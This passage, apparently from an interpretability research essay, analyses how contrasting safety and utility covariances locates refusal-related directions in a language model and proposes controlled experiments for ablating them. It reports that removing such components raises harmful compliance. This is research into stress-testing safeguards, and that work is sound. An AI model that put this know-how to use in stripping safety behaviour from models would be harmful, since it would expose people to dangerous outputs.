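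The method fails if the harmful prompts also differ in topic. Suppose f₁ now stands for chemistry, which the harmless prompts rarely mention, so f₁ also has a mean square of 0.01 on utility data. Then A_safe = 100 A_util, every direction is a solution with κ = 100, and the calculation can't distinguish refusal from chemistry. If chemistry is rarer, with a mean square of 0.005, the top solution has κ = 200 and detects chemistry but not refusal. Adding harmless prompts about chemistry would bring the mean square of f₁ on utility data back to 1 and restore the first result.

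The method finds nothing new when activations are centred on the harmless mean and harmful prompts differ from harmless ones only by a shift r in mean activation. Then A_safe = A_util + rrᵀ, the top solution is proportional to A_util⁻¹r, and multiplying it by A_util gives r, the ordinary refusal direction. The contrast can add a new direction to edit only if harmful requests also change how activations vary around their mean.

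### The missing experiment

A direct test of K-FAC would solve the same problem for the gradient covariances,

G_safe u = κ′ G_util u,

and pair each u with each v. Under K-FAC's assumptions, the weight direction u vᵀ has κ′κ times as much curvature on refusals as on matched harmless requests. This is the ratio of safety curvature to general curvature that the Fisher studies left out. Because K-FAC averages activations and gradients separately, the researcher should also measure the curvature of the most promising pairs directly on both data sets, as EK-FAC does.

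The gradients should come only from the reply, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. In the basic design, the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so the contrast in G could reflect only the words "I can't". Adding two groups would help to separate harm from declining. One is harmless requests that the model refuses, such as questions it can't answer, and the other is harmful requests that it answers. A component for recognising harm should respond to both harmful groups, and a component for declining should respond to both refused groups.

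The experiment should compare these components with ordinary K-FAC eigenvectors from general text, difference of means, SAE features and single neurons. Each method should have the same labelled prompts for choosing its directions, since Jørgensen and Hansen's result suggests how much the choice matters. A convincing comparison would also need these controls:

1. **Random subspaces of equal rank.** Removing five components should affect refusal more than removing five random ones from the same matrix. In the smallest model Winninger tested, random removals alone doubled harmful compliance.
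2. **Equal utility loss.** An edit that stops 80% of refusals and adds 0.10 nats to the loss on ordinary text isn't necessarily better than one that stops 60% and adds 0.01. Methods should be compared at the same cost, and the cost should include the quality of free-form replies.
3. **Held-out kinds of harm.** If the covariances come from requests about fraud and weapons, the test should use others, such as privacy. A component that reads topics would fail here.
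4. **Over-refusal.** The test set needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with questions the model declines for lack of knowledge. Without them, a component for declining in general would look like a safety mechanism.
5. **Resampled data.** The researcher should repeat the calculation with new prompts and compare the subspaces. Running it on two halves of the harmless set would show how large κ becomes through sampling noise alone.
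6. **Blind labelling.** One person should describe each component without knowing which method produced it, and another should use the description to predict which new prompts activate it. Random directions should be among the components, because people can find a plausible label for almost anything.
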